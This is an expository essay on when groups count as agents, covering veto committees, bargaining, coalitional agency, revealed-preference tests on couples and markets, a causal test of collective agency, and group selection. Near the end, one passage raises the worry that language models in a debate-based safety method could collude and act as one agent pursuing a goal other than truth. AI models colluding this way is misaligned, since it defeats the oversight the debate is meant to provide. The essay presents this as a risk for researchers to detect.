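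Over a long period, giving more weight to members who predict better can change whose goals the group pursues. Suppose two members start with equal weights, and ten times in a row one gives a 60 per cent probability to what happens and the other gives it 40 per cent. The better forecaster ends up with about 98 per cent of the weight. Both members agreed to the arrangement because each expected to benefit, but the loser's grandchildren may not feel bound by it. The result assumes that the members know each other's beliefs when they make the agreement and still disagree.

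### Vetoes and sure losses

A group can lose money when its majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose the council choosing between an arena, a bridge and a clinic has settled on the arena. A contractor offers to switch to the clinic for a small fee, and Omar and Ruth vote to accept. Lena and Omar then vote to pay for a switch to the bridge, and Lena and Ruth vote to pay for a switch back to the arena. The council has paid three fees for the project it already had. Philosophers call this a money pump and often argue that preferences must be consistent because inconsistent ones expose an agent to a sure loss.

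If each councillor had a veto, the contractor would earn nothing, because Lena would block any move away from the arena. A committee that requires unanimity accepts a change only if it leaves no member worse off, counting the fee. Therefore, no series of such changes can return the committee to its original project with less money.

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, points out that a committee can have this protection without being able to rank all its options. The utilities below come from an example in *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), in which two friends choose a pizza topping, but they could also describe how the two villages value the uses of a field they own together.

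| Use of the field | Utility for Upham | Utility for Lowick |
|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 1 | 2 |
| Park | 2 | 3 |
| Allotments | 3 | 1 |

Each village can veto any change. If the field is pasture, Lowick will block allotments, but both villages will accept a park. If it is a park, Lowick will block allotments and both will block pasture. If it is allotments, Upham will block every change. Offered all three options, the villages therefore end up with allotments if they started with allotments, and with a park otherwise.

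The group has no preference between allotments and either pasture or the park, so its preferences are incomplete. These gaps can't be treated as ties, because if allotments tied with both pasture and the park, pasture would tie with the park, and both villages prefer the park. So no utility function can describe what the villages want as a group.

Wentworth also argues the converse, that if preferences over a finite number of options contain no cycles, some committee of utility maximisers with vetoes would have the same preferences. This makes a committee a convenient model for anything with incomplete preferences, including a person, but it does not show that the person really contains a committee.

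Wentworth explains that a market's choices can also depend on its history. Traders exchange goods only when neither side expects to lose, so a market can be hard to exploit. But what the market as a whole will buy depends on which traders have become rich, and the rich traders will not spontaneously vote to redistribute their wealth. Two markets with the same prices could therefore make different choices. Economists say that such a market has no representative agent, meaning a single utility maximiser who would behave as the market does.

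A veto gives each member the power of an oligarch in Gibbard's theorem. It also favours members who like the existing arrangement. Lowick, who dislikes the allotments, can block them if the field is still pasture, but can't use a veto to remove them if somebody dug them long ago.

### Contracts that complete a group's preferences

Wentworth later changed his mind about markets and committees, after Nate Soares persuaded him that members with vetoes could do better by making contracts. Soares recounts the exchange in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). A committee that avoids sure losses may still miss gains that all its members would welcome.

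Suppose the villages expect one of two equally likely offers. In one case the field is pasture, and a gardening club offers to turn it into allotments. In the other it is already allotments, and a charity offers to turn it into a park. Lowick would veto the club's offer and Upham would veto the charity's. But before they know which offer will come, each can promise to give up its veto if the other does.

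| Agreement | If the club makes an offer | If the charity makes an offer | Upham's average utility | Lowick's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | pasture | allotments | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both give them up | allotments | park | 2.5 | 2 |

Both villages gain because the field is as likely as before to become allotments, but if it doesn't, it will now become a park, which both prefer to pasture. The contract also completes the group's preferences, since the group now ranks the park above allotments and allotments above pasture.

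If the charity's offer is three times as likely as the club's, this contract lowers Upham's average from 2.5 to 2.25. The villages can correct for this with a random draw when they sign. Lowick gives up its veto for certain, but Upham gives up its own with a probability of only one third. Upham's average then rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and Lowick's from 1.25 to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar lottery is available whenever a group prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. Members therefore have a reason to keep making contracts until the group behaves like a single utility maximiser.

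The contract works only because each village has something to offer. If the field is already allotments and neither village expects that to change, Upham gains nothing by giving up its veto. Lowick could offer money or a concession on another issue, which would work if Upham wanted it enough. A member who won't trade the issue for anything will keep the veto, and the group's preferences will stay incomplete.

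Someone also has to enforce the contract. If the club makes its offer, Lowick has to accept its least preferred use of the field in return for a concession that Upham never has to make. A court can hold the villages to this, but states that make a similar deal usually have to rely on reputation or on the hope that they will need each other again.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument assumes shared beliefs. Suppose Upham thinks the charity's offer is three times as likely as the club's, and Lowick thinks the reverse. Each then expects to concede three times as often as the other does. A village loses 1 by conceding and gains 2 when the other concedes, so each expects to lose 0.75 and gain only 0.5. A lottery cannot help, because reducing one village's chance of conceding makes the deal worse for the other. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might rescue the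 argument. But members who bet on their disagreements are in the same position as Alice and Bob, and their group will not have fixed weights.

Members may also hide how much they want a deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, then under fairly general conditions no voluntary scheme can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. This result bears on Wentworth and Lorell's challenge to economists, most of whom think that real markets have no representative agent. If there are gains from completing a market's preferences, they ask, why has nobody become rich by arranging the contracts? Some of those profits may still be available, but it seems at least as likely that many of the contracts would cost more to arrange than they are worth.

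### Whether incomplete preferences are irrational

Writers on AI safety often say that "coherence theorems" prove an agent risks choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards unless it maximises expected utility. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that none of the theorems they cite proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that a utility function can describe an agent's preferences if and only if they meet four conditions. One condition, completeness, requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The theorem does not show that an agent who violates a condition will lose anything. The complete class theorem does concern inferior strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete.

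Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still have none if the egg comes with a dollar. They might then trade the egg and the dollar for the album, and later trade the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that cases like this show that rationality requires completeness. Thornley replies that the person can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one they have already turned down. This policy never requires them to act against a preference.

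In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley proposes a similar rule for missed gains. An agent should not follow one sequence of trades if another available sequence would be at least as good by all its utility functions and better by one. Suppose the field is pasture and the charity will fund a park only on land that is already allotments. An agent that follows this rule will accept the allotments to get the park, without forming a general preference between the two. One reader objected that such an agent completes its preferences anyway, a little at a time. Thornley disagrees, but he concedes that an agent with preferential gaps may have no reason to keep them.

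His rule seems adequate for a single agent that can carry out its own plans, but it works less well for members with separate vetoes. Once the field has become allotments, Upham prefers them to a park and will block the charity. Lowick foresees this and refuses the allotments, so the field stays pasture although both villages would prefer a park. To follow Thornley's rule as a group, they would need the kind of binding promise that Wentworth and Lorell describe. Groups can therefore gain from becoming more like a single maximiser, even if no theorem proves that a rational agent must be one, but only where their members can trust one another to keep such promises.

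### Nash bargaining

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much each member should count. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to the bargaining problem that depends on what each side would have if the talks failed. One measures how much each member would gain over that fallback and chooses the agreement for which the product of the gains is largest. Nash showed that this is the only solution that meets four conditions:

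- No other agreement is better for one side without being worse for the other.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- Changing the units of either side's utility makes no difference.
- Removing agreements that the sides would not have chosen makes no difference.

If Upham and Lowick get no project unless they agree, the product of their utilities is 4 × 4 = 16 for the bus and zero for a school in either village. A coin toss between the schools gives 5 × 5 = 25, the highest available. If Lowick multiplies its utilities by three, every product triples and the coin toss still has the highest, whereas the unadjusted sum would favour Lowick's school.

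The outcome depends heavily on the fallback. Suppose Upham could build a smaller school by itself, worth 6 to it and nothing to Lowick. Nash's solution then gives Upham's school an 80 per cent chance, which is worth 8 to Upham and 2 to Lowick, a gain of 2 each over the fallback. Without that option, Upham could get the same odds by credibly threatening to do 6 units of damage to Lowick if the talks fail. The goals a group reaches by bargaining may therefore reflect its members' power to hurt one another as well as their wishes.

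Nash's solution also conflicts with Harsanyi's assumption that the group maximises expected utility. A coin toss's expected utility is the average of its two results' utilities, which cannot exceed both, so an expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers the toss to both results. The villages may well prefer the toss because it is fair. But suppose Upham wins the toss, and Lowick asks to bargain again. If the villages applied Nash's solution again, they would toss the coin again, and could go on doing so without building a school. The agreement is useful only if they treat the result as binding.

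### Coalitional agency

Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024) suggests that bargaining among parts may be a basic feature of agents, and that the parts need not merge into a single maximiser. Ngo treats an agent's goals as parts that look after their own interests, and assumes that the agent also wants to make its goals more systematic. Bargaining between that wish and the existing goals shapes how the goals change. Outside pressures can strengthen or weaken a part's position, but they do not dominate the agent's behaviour. A part that gained influence early may keep it even after other parts become much more capable.

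Ngo thinks companies and countries can work in the same way. His example is the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has been balancing their rights against central power ever since. One of the original bargains, still in the Constitution, lets any state veto the loss of its own equal vote in the Senate. Wyoming still has this protection, although California now has more than sixty times as many people.

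Ngo has since argued that members should bargain mainly over procedures, because they cannot foresee every decision they will have to make. He favours procedures that give members no reason to lie. Adding up reported utilities does give them a reason, because Lowick could get its school by exaggerating. When two people share a cake, one can cut it and let the other choose a piece. The cutter can guarantee herself what she considers half without asking what the other person likes.

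Critics have replied that members who bargain well would end up as a single maximiser anyway. Critch and Russell show that if members share the same beliefs, any agreement that can't be improved for one member without making another worse off maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo answers that this assumes honest members who keep their word even after they have lost, and that real coalitions need rules for members who might not. This is reasonable, but it makes coalitional agency a theory of what agents do when trust is limited, and a group whose members trusted each other more might still merge.

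Ngo asks what would make the agreements binding without outside enforcement. Later members may know that their predecessors made a serious mistake and want to break the bargain. He suggests that they might keep it because they want their own successors to keep the bargains they make. He also worries that a coalition that gives every part a say in every decision will become as dysfunctional as an old bureaucracy, so he considers giving each part its own area of responsibility.

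Such a division might make the coalition hard to recognise as an agent. Suppose one member runs defence, a vote settles taxes and a lottery decides who gets land. The members may all accept and follow these procedures, but the resulting decisions need not serve any common set of goals. An observer trying to predict the coalition's next decision might learn more from its rules than from trying to identify its goals.

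## Testing a group's behaviour for signs of a single agent

An observer often knows what a group did without knowing what its members wanted or how they settled their differences. If a group is an agent because of the way it functions, as List and Pettit hold, its behaviour alone should give some evidence of whether it is one. Economists have long looked for this evidence in what households and markets buy at different prices. A newer test is to model the group as one player and check whether the model still predicts the group's behaviour after something about the members changes.

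### Revealed preference

Suppose a couple has 9 pounds a week to spend on wine and cheese. Wine costs more in the first week, and cheese costs more in the second.

| Week | Price of wine | Price of cheese | What the couple buys | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 wine, 1 cheese | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 wine, 4 cheese | 6 |

In the first week the couple bought four wines and one cheese, though they could have bought one wine and four cheeses for 6 pounds and had 3 pounds left for more of either. If they always like to have more, they must have preferred what they bought. In the second week they bought one wine and four cheeses, though they could have had four wines and one cheese for 6 pounds. No stable preference can rank each purchase above the other, so the couple did not choose as one consistent person would.

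The explanation is that Ines shopped in the first week and Jon in the second. Ines spends eight ninths of any budget on wine and the rest on cheese, and Jon does the reverse. Each is consistent. If Ines had also shopped in the second week, she would have bought eight wines and half a cheese. She could not have afforded that basket in the first week, when it would have cost 16.50, so her choice that week gives no reason to think she liked it less.

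Economists call the general condition for consistency the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. A buyer directly reveals a preference for A over B by choosing A when B costs no more. A buyer who reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C also reveals one for A over C, through a chain. GARP requires that a buyer who has revealed a preference for A over B, directly or through a chain, never chooses B when A is strictly cheaper. Hal Varian showed in 1982 that purchases satisfy this condition if and only if the buyer could have been maximising the same utility function every time. Researchers can therefore test for a single stable preference without guessing what it is.

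The couple would have passed the test, despite their different tastes, if they had split the money equally every week and each spent their half in the usual proportions. They would have bought 2.25 wines and 4.5 cheeses in the first week, and 4.5 wines and 2.25 cheeses in the second. Each week's purchase would have cost 11.25 at the other week's prices, which is more than they had, so one stable preference can explain both. With tastes like theirs, splitting the money equally has the same result as maximising the sum of their utilities with equal weights. When they take turns, all the weight moves from one partner to the other. Shifting weights also prevented Critch and Russell's cake-dividing machine from maximising any fixed sum.

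### Couples and single people

Economists once routinely applied the theory of the individual consumer to entire households. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested this practice on Canadian household budget surveys. The theory predicts that a consumer's reactions to prices are symmetric. Suppose the price of wine rises slightly and the consumer receives just enough extra money to compensate. The effect on how much cheese she buys should equal the effect on how much wine she buys if the price of cheese rises by the same amount, again with compensation. Purchases by single people fit this prediction, but purchases by couples did not.

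Browning and Chiappori then assumed only that couples make efficient, or Pareto-optimal, decisions. In such a household, prices can disturb the symmetry only by changing the balance of power between the partners. A single number can describe this balance between two people, so the disturbance must follow one pattern across all goods. The couples' purchases were compatible with this looser theory, which economists call the collective model. But a household can fit the model without being a collective agent, as Ines and Jon do when they take turns.

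The Canadian test had to assume a particular formula for preferences, so couples might have failed because the formula was wrong. *The Collective Model of Household Consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2007) avoided this problem by deriving GARP-like conditions for the collective model that use only prices and quantities. *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2009) applied both GARP and the collective conditions to Russian households that reported their spending eight times between 1994 and 2003. The sample was 108 single adults and 148 couples, all employed and living without children. The reports covered 21 kinds of goods and services, from bread and potatoes to clothing and rent. The researchers tested each household separately, so they did not have to assume that different households had the same tastes.

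All the single people satisfied GARP, but 31 of the 148 couples (21 per cent) violated it. Seven of these 31 couples were consistent over their first two reports and over their last six, but not over all eight, as one would expect if the balance of power had shifted once. All the couples were compatible with the collective model.

Cherchye and colleagues also tested how far the balance would have to shift. In each report, one partner receives a fixed smaller share of everything and the other receives the rest, but they can swap shares between reports. A couple passes if some sequence of swaps makes both partners consistent. If the smaller share is 50 per cent, swapping makes no difference, so the test is the same as GARP. If the smaller share is zero, one partner decides everything each time, as Ines and Jon do. The last column of the table shows how often simulated couples failed when they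 spent the same budgets at random.

| Smaller share | Real couples that failed (of 148) | Random couples that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31 | 12.63% |
| 49.5% | 19 | 11.74% |
| 49% | 16 | 10.17% |
| 47% | 5 | 5.89% |
| 45% | 1 | 4.05% |
| 40% | 0 | 2.15% |
| 0% | 0 | 0.05% |

Shifts in each partner's share between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent are enough to explain the failures of 12 of the 31 couples. A couple can therefore violate GARP while behaving almost exactly like one person. GARP only tests whether a group is consistent, and for many purposes it would be more useful to know how far the group is from consistency.

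A pass is weak evidence too, because only about 13 per cent of the random couples violated GARP, a smaller share than among the real couples. Many of the 117 couples that passed might therefore have done so whatever their preferences. One reason is that a household can violate GARP only if its budgets overlap in certain ways. A household that grows richer every year while prices hardly change cannot violate it, because it can always afford its old purchases but could never have afforded its new ones before.

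The collective model is even harder to violate, since partners who take turns could produce almost any set of purchases. The result for a smaller share of 40 per cent is more informative. Only about 2 per cent of random couples fail at that level, but 96 per cent of the simulated samples contained at least one such failure, and the real sample contained none.

Cherchye and colleagues infer from the single people's results that individual tastes were stable, and therefore that the couples' violations came from shifts in bargaining power. This seems the most natural reading, provided the single people's budgets gave them similar opportunities to fail the test. But couples may also have changed their tastes together over nine years, for example because one partner became ill and both started to eat differently.

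Other households are not even efficient. Christopher Udry found in 1994 that farming households in Burkina Faso worked women's plots less intensively than otherwise similar plots farmed by men. Such a household could usually grow more by moving some labour or fertiliser from the man's plots to the woman's, and divide the extra crop so that both gained. Some couples do not act for one stable set of goals even though they know each other well and meet every day, so it would be rash to assume that a nation does. But a larger group won't necessarily do worse, because a constitution may fix its members' relative power more firmly than a marriage does.

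### Market demand

Markets can fail the same test. Suppose a village consists of a fisherman who owns 90 fish and a baker who owns 90 loaves. The fisherman always wants to end up with four fish for each loaf, and the baker with four loaves for each fish. Each spends the full value of what he owns on his preferred mixture. The price of a loaf stays at 1, while the price of a fish rises from 1 to 2.

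| | Demand when fish cost 1 | Demand when fish cost 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisherman | 72 fish, 18 loaves | 80 fish, 20 loaves |
| Baker | 18 fish, 72 loaves | 15 fish, 60 loaves |
| Village | 90 fish, 90 loaves | 95 fish, 80 loaves |

The higher price makes the fisherman richer, and he wants to spend most of the gain on fish, so the village wants more fish. At the old prices, the village had 180 to spend, and its new demands would have cost 175. At the new prices, it has 270, and its old demands would cost exactly 270. Each time, the village chose one combination when it could have afforded the other, with 5 to spare at the old prices. This violates GARP, even though both traders are consistent.

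The inconsistency would disappear if a tax kept each man's share of the village's income at one half. At the new prices the village would then choose 82.5 fish and 105 loaves, which would have cost 187.50 at the old prices, more than it had. The tax has the same effect as splitting the money equally between Ines and Jon.

*What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes* (2012) explains how economists came to ask whether maximising behaviour could lie behind a market's pattern of demand, as they had long asked about individuals. They studied excess demand, the quantity of a good that people want at given prices minus the quantity they own. Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, proved that over some range of prices, a market's excess demand for one good can follow any polynomial, even if everyone in the market maximises utility. Excess demand could therefore rise and fall many times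 as the price goes up.

Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu extended the result, and by 1974 Debreu had proved a general version for markets with at least as many people as goods. Economists call it the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem. As Quah explains, demand in an economy of utility maximisers must change without sudden jumps as prices change. It must also satisfy Walras' law, under which the total value of excess demand is zero because people spend exactly what they have. Theorists can say little else about how the economy will behave.

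Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that the theorem still holds if everyone has the same preferences and people differ only in what they own. Many economic models nevertheless assume that a country's consumers behave like a single representative agent. Kirman argues in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992) that this assumption is unjustified and usually misleads economists.

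The theorem describes what can happen, so a particular market might still behave much like one consumer. Its demands might be fairly consistent, for example, if the distribution of wealth stays roughly the same when prices change. An economist who claims this needs evidence about that market, because the rationality of its traders proves almost nothing about how the market as a whole behaves.

### Predicting a group under interventions

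*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test that applies to any kind of decision. A group counts as an agent if its joint behaviour can be predicted by treating it as a single agent pursuing a goal. The predictions must also hold under interventions, which are deliberate changes to the members or their surroundings.

The test models the same situation as two games and compares them. The low-level game has a separate player for every member, each with her own options and utility, and the high-level game has a single player for the whole group. A mapping translates outcomes and interventions from the first game into the second. For example, it might translate the votes of a thousand citizens into one national level of pollution, and a campaign that changes 200 citizens' minds into a change in the country's goal.

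To test whether the games match, a researcher makes a change to the members, works out how they all respond, and translates the outcome into the terms of the high-level game. She then translates the change itself into those terms and works out how the single player responds. Both calculations must give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, for every intervention the mapping covers and also when nobody intervenes. A model that only summarised the group's past behaviour would pass when nobody intervenes, but could easily fail once something changed.

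Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with actor-critic systems, which are used in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems with rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic's goal is to predict accurately and the actor's is to get a high score from the critic, so neither has the reward itself as its goal.

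Suppose the actor can turn left or right. It reaches a certain room 30 per cent of the time if it turns left and 80 per cent if it turns right. A reward appears 90 per cent of the time in that room and 10 per cent elsewhere. An accurate critic predicts an average reward of 0.34 for left and 0.74 for right, so the actor turns right. If someone swaps the two reward rates, the predictions change to 0.66 and 0.26, and the actor turns left. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for all such probabilities, as long as the critic and the actor each respond as well as they can.

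The proof settles a puzzle about these systems by showing that the actor and critic together can have a goal that neither has alone. A standard method for analysing incentives suggests that neither part has any reason to influence where the system ends up, although the system as a whole plainly does. Kenton and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that one could model the pair as a single agent, but did not explain what would justify this.

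Members can also share a goal completely without forming an agent. Suppose two offices each get a benefit of 2 if both use a new computer program, 1 if both use the old one and nothing if they use different ones. A single agent in charge of both would always choose the new program. But if both offices use the old one, neither gains by switching alone, so they may never switch. A one-agent model fails the test because it leaves out this possibility. The model would pass if each office chose on the correct assumption that the other would make the same choice. Whether the offices are a collective agent therefore depends on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want.

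### A simulation of five countries

Jørgensen and colleagues also test whether one can treat countries as agents when their citizens vote on how much to pollute. Each citizen has the utility aq − bq² − dQ², where q is her own country's pollution, Q is the total for all countries, and a, b and d vary between citizens. One can think of a as the benefit of polluting activities, b as the local cost and d as the harm from global pollution.

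Everyone in a country faces the same q and Q, so adding up its citizens' utilities gives

(sum of a) × q − (sum of b) × q² − (sum of d) × Q².

If A, B and D stand for the three sums, the country's utility is Aq − Bq² − DQ², which has the same form as each citizen's. For example, 4q − q² − Q² and 6q − 3q² − 2Q² add up to 10q − 4q² − 3Q². A country that maximises this total, taking other countries' pollution as given, will choose q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q. If a tax or a campaign changes the preferences of hundreds of citizens by reducing their values of a, only A changes in the country's utility, falling by the sum of the reductions.

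Whether a country behaves this way depends on how it makes decisions, and the simulation compares three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their values of a, b and d, and the country chooses the pollution level that maximises the sum of their utilities. The rule includes payments that remove any advantage from lying. Under the median rule, the country adopts the median of the levels its citizens vote for. Under the random dictator rule, it picks one citizen at random and does what she wants.

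The same change can have different effects under VCG and the median rule. Suppose three citizens care only about their own country's pollution, all with b = 1, and their values of a are 2, 6 and 10. Their preferred levels are 1, 3 and 5, and both rules give 3. If a tax reduces the third citizen's a from 10 to 7, VCG lowers pollution to 2.5, but the median stays at 3. So under the median rule, you can't work out the change in the country's goal by adding up the changes in its citizens' preferences.

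Jørgensen and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to learn the translation. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total and lowered the citizens' values of a by random amounts. They trained the network on 1,000 such interventions and tested it on 500 new ones. The baseline is a prediction that the interventions would have no effect on pollution. The figures are average errors, summed over the five countries.

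| Voting rule | Error of the model with countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents reduces the error by 95 per cent for VCG and by 89 per cent for the median rule. For VCG, the algebra guarantees a perfect match, so the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. The result for the median rule is more informative because nobody knew in advance how well the model would fit.

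Under the random dictator rule, the model is 9 per cent worse than the baseline. The country has the same problem as Ines and Jon, because each citizen would rule consistently but the next draw usually picks a different one. In principle, a high-level player whose preferences changed at random might give the right probabilities, but a country like that would hardly have goals of its own.

### How easily a group can pass

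A constant utility function fits any behaviour. If a group is indifferent between all outcomes, everything it does is a best choice, whether it signs a treaty or breaks it. Such a model never makes a false prediction because it rules nothing out. An observer can also invent a utility function afterwards that ranks whatever the group did above everything else.

To exclude empty cases, Jørgensen and colleagues define a non-trivial agent as one whose way of responding to what it observes changes in at least some circumstances. If someone rewired a heating system so that it cooled the house, a person who wanted to be warm would stop switching the system on. A thermostat that still switched it on whenever the house was cold would be following a fixed rule, so it would not qualify, although it arguably meets List's conditions for agency.

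They also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if all its members follow fixed rules of this kind, because the group's combined rule can't change if no member's rule ever does. The proof requires the games to match closely, with the high-level game keeping every relevant difference in what the members observe. The result lets researchers rule out collective agency in some cases, but few human groups are so rigid.

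The simulation has a related weakness. Rearranging the formula for a country's best choice gives A/B = 2q + 2(D/B)Q, so for any pollution levels, some values of A/B make those levels the best choices for all five countries. If officials raised pollution whenever their citizens turned against it, a network could learn to translate lower values of a into a higher A, and the model would predict the officials' decisions very well. A low error therefore shows that pollution depends on citizens' preferences in some regular way, but not that the countries have the goals one would expect.

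A harder test would hold the preferences of a country's own citizens fixed, change preferences abroad, and check whether the country's reaction to foreign pollution matches the formula. Jørgensen and colleagues run ten interventions of this kind for each country under VCG and the median rule, but they use them to estimate D/B rather than to score the model. They could also restrict the translation in advance, for example by requiring that a country's A fall when its citizens' values of a fall. They say such restrictions should depend on the context.

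Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and acknowledge that VCG is an unrealistic way to run a country. The simulated citizens have known utilities, make a single decision and have settled into an equilibrium, where none of them would gain by acting differently alone. Real citizens change their minds and learn from one another, and they may keep adjusting to each other without ever settling. Researchers cannot alter a thousand real people's preferences at will, though a new tax or price change might sometimes serve as a substitute. If the method worked on real countries, a diplomat could estimate how one would react to another's policy without modelling every citizen.

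Jørgensen and colleagues developed the test largely because they worry that several AI systems might unintentionally form a larger agent. One proposed safety method has two language models argue opposite sides of a question so that each exposes the other's errors. If the models colluded, they might behave as one agent with a goal other than finding the truth. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using the test to look for such goals in groups of language models that exchange messages or share a memory, but they do not try it on any such group.

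Neither test measures fidelity. If one citizen ruled a simulated country permanently, the country's utility would be hers, which already has the right form, and the high-level game would match perfectly. A country that picks a new dictator at random for each decision fails that test, even though it gives every citizen an equal chance of getting her way. Likewise, Ines and Jon would have satisfied GARP if Ines had done all the shopping and bought only wine, regardless of what Jon wanted.

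## When biologists count a group as one organism

Honeybees keep their hive warm, share out the search for food and die stinging intruders, so it is natural to explain their behavior by the colony's needs. Biologists have compared insect colonies with single animals for more than a century. *Superorganismal anisogamy* likens queens and males to an animal's reproductive tissue and workers to the rest of its body. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler used the word "superorganism" for such colonies in 1911.

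An economist can find that a household behaves like one consumer without knowing why, but biologists have a general explanation of why the parts of an animal work together. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, and a heart or a liver contributes to descendants only if the animal reproduces. The members of a group, however, may each be able to reproduce separately. A worker bee that lays her own eggs while her sisters tend the queen's may gain descendants even if the colony raises fewer young. Selection acts on members as well as on groups, so it can favour members that work against their group.

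### Selection within and between groups

Suppose eight animals live in two groups of four, and some of them cooperate, for example by watching for predators. An animal's fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring, is 1 plus twice the share of its group that cooperates, minus 0.4 if it cooperates itself. Offspring behave as their parents did. One group starts with three cooperators and the other with one.

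| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 2.1 | 1.1 | |
| Fitness of a defector | 2.5 | 1.5 | |
| Offspring of cooperators | 6.3 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| All offspring | 8.8 | 5.6 | 14.4 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 71.6% | 19.6% | 51.4% |

The cooperators' share falls within each group, since a cooperator leaves 0.4 fewer offspring than a defector in the same group. Their share of the whole population still rises, because Group 1 starts with half the animals but produces 61 per cent of the offspring, most of them cooperators.

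The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1972 that separates these effects. Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, write it in essentially this form:

w × Δp = Cov(group fitness, group share) + average of Cov(individual fitness, individual trait) within each group

Here w is the average fitness in the population and Δp is the change in the cooperators' share. A covariance is the average product of two quantities' differences from their means, so it is positive if they tend to be high together. The first covariance is between a group's average fitness and its share of cooperators, across all groups. The second is between a member's fitness and its type within one group, counting a cooperator as 1 and a defector as 0.

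The average fitness of group 1 is 2.2, which is 0.4 above the population's average of 1.8, and its share of cooperators is 0.25 above the population's. Group 2 is equally far below on both. The covariance between groups is therefore 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. Within each group, cooperators have lower fitness than the other members, so the covariance is negative, at −0.075. The two covariances add up to 0.025, and dividing by the average fitness of 1.8 gives a rise of 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, in the population's share of cooperators.

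The result depends on how the cooperators are distributed. If each group had two, the groups would be equally productive, and the cooperators' share would fall to 44.4 per cent. If all four were in one group, there would be no selection within groups, and their share would rise to 72.2 per cent. Even the original gain is temporary unless groups mix or new ones form. If the groups stayed separate, the cooperators' share would fall in both every generation until they disappeared.

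Other biologists analyse the same case as kin selection, in which a gene spreads because its carriers help relatives who are likely to carry it too. *The purpose of adaptation* gives the rule that a trait spreads if the benefit from social partners, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the trait's cost. Relatedness here is a statistical measure of how well an animal's trait predicts that of its partners. If an animal counts as one of its own partners, relatedness in the example is 0.25. Multiplying this by the benefit of 2 gives 0.5, which exceeds the cost of 0.4, so the trait spreads. The rule and Price's equation always give the same answer about whether a trait spreads.

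Price's equation can give a positive term for selection between groups even when living in a group has no effect on how many offspring an individual leaves. The biologist George Williams illustrated this by contrasting a fleet herd of deer with a herd of fleet deer. Suppose two herds have the same proportions of fast and slow deer as the earlier groups had of cooperators and defectors. Fast deer leave two offspring and slow deer leave one, whichever herd they are in. The equation attributes a quarter of the increase in fast deer to selection between herds, although no deer benefits from its companions' speed.

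To separate such cases, Okasha and Paternotte recommend contextual analysis, which estimates how an animal's fitness depends on the make-up of its group when its own trait is held constant. For the deer, the group's effect is zero. For the cooperators, the group's effect is 0.125 and the individual's is −0.1, which again add up to 0.025.

### When a group can be treated as maximising its fitness

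Selection between groups can thus favour cooperation, but that doesn't make a group an agent. In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen ask when a biologist can treat a group as if it were trying to leave as many offspring as possible. In this picture, the group chooses among all the bodily forms and behaviours it could have to maximise its expected reproductive success. Treating the group as an agent is justified to the extent that the picture correctly predicts which genes will spread.

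Gardner and Grafen test the picture with six logical links between what is best for groups and what selection does. For example, no new gene should be able to spread if every group is doing as well as it can, but some new gene should if all groups do equally badly. If some groups do better than others, genes should spread according to how strongly they are associated with the better groups.

The first of these predictions can easily fail. Suppose that a cooperator gives up 0.6 units of fitness instead of 0.4, and that every group of four consists entirely of cooperators. Each animal then has a fitness of 2.4, and no group could have a higher average. If a mutant defector appears in one group, its fitness is 2.5, so the gene for defecting spreads, even though the average in its group drops to 2.05. A biologist who considered only what was best for the group would have predicted that the gene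 would not spread.

Gardner and Grafen find that all six links hold for clonal groups, whose members are genetically identical. There, a gene for defecting would occur only in groups made up entirely of defectors, who would have a fitness of 1, and it would disappear. Four links hold if members differ genetically but something completely suppresses competition among them, so that each has, on average, an equal share of the group's offspring. The mutant defector would then have 2.05 offspring on average, fewer than the cooperators in other groups, and its gene would decline. None of the links is guaranteed if members differ genetically and are free to compete.

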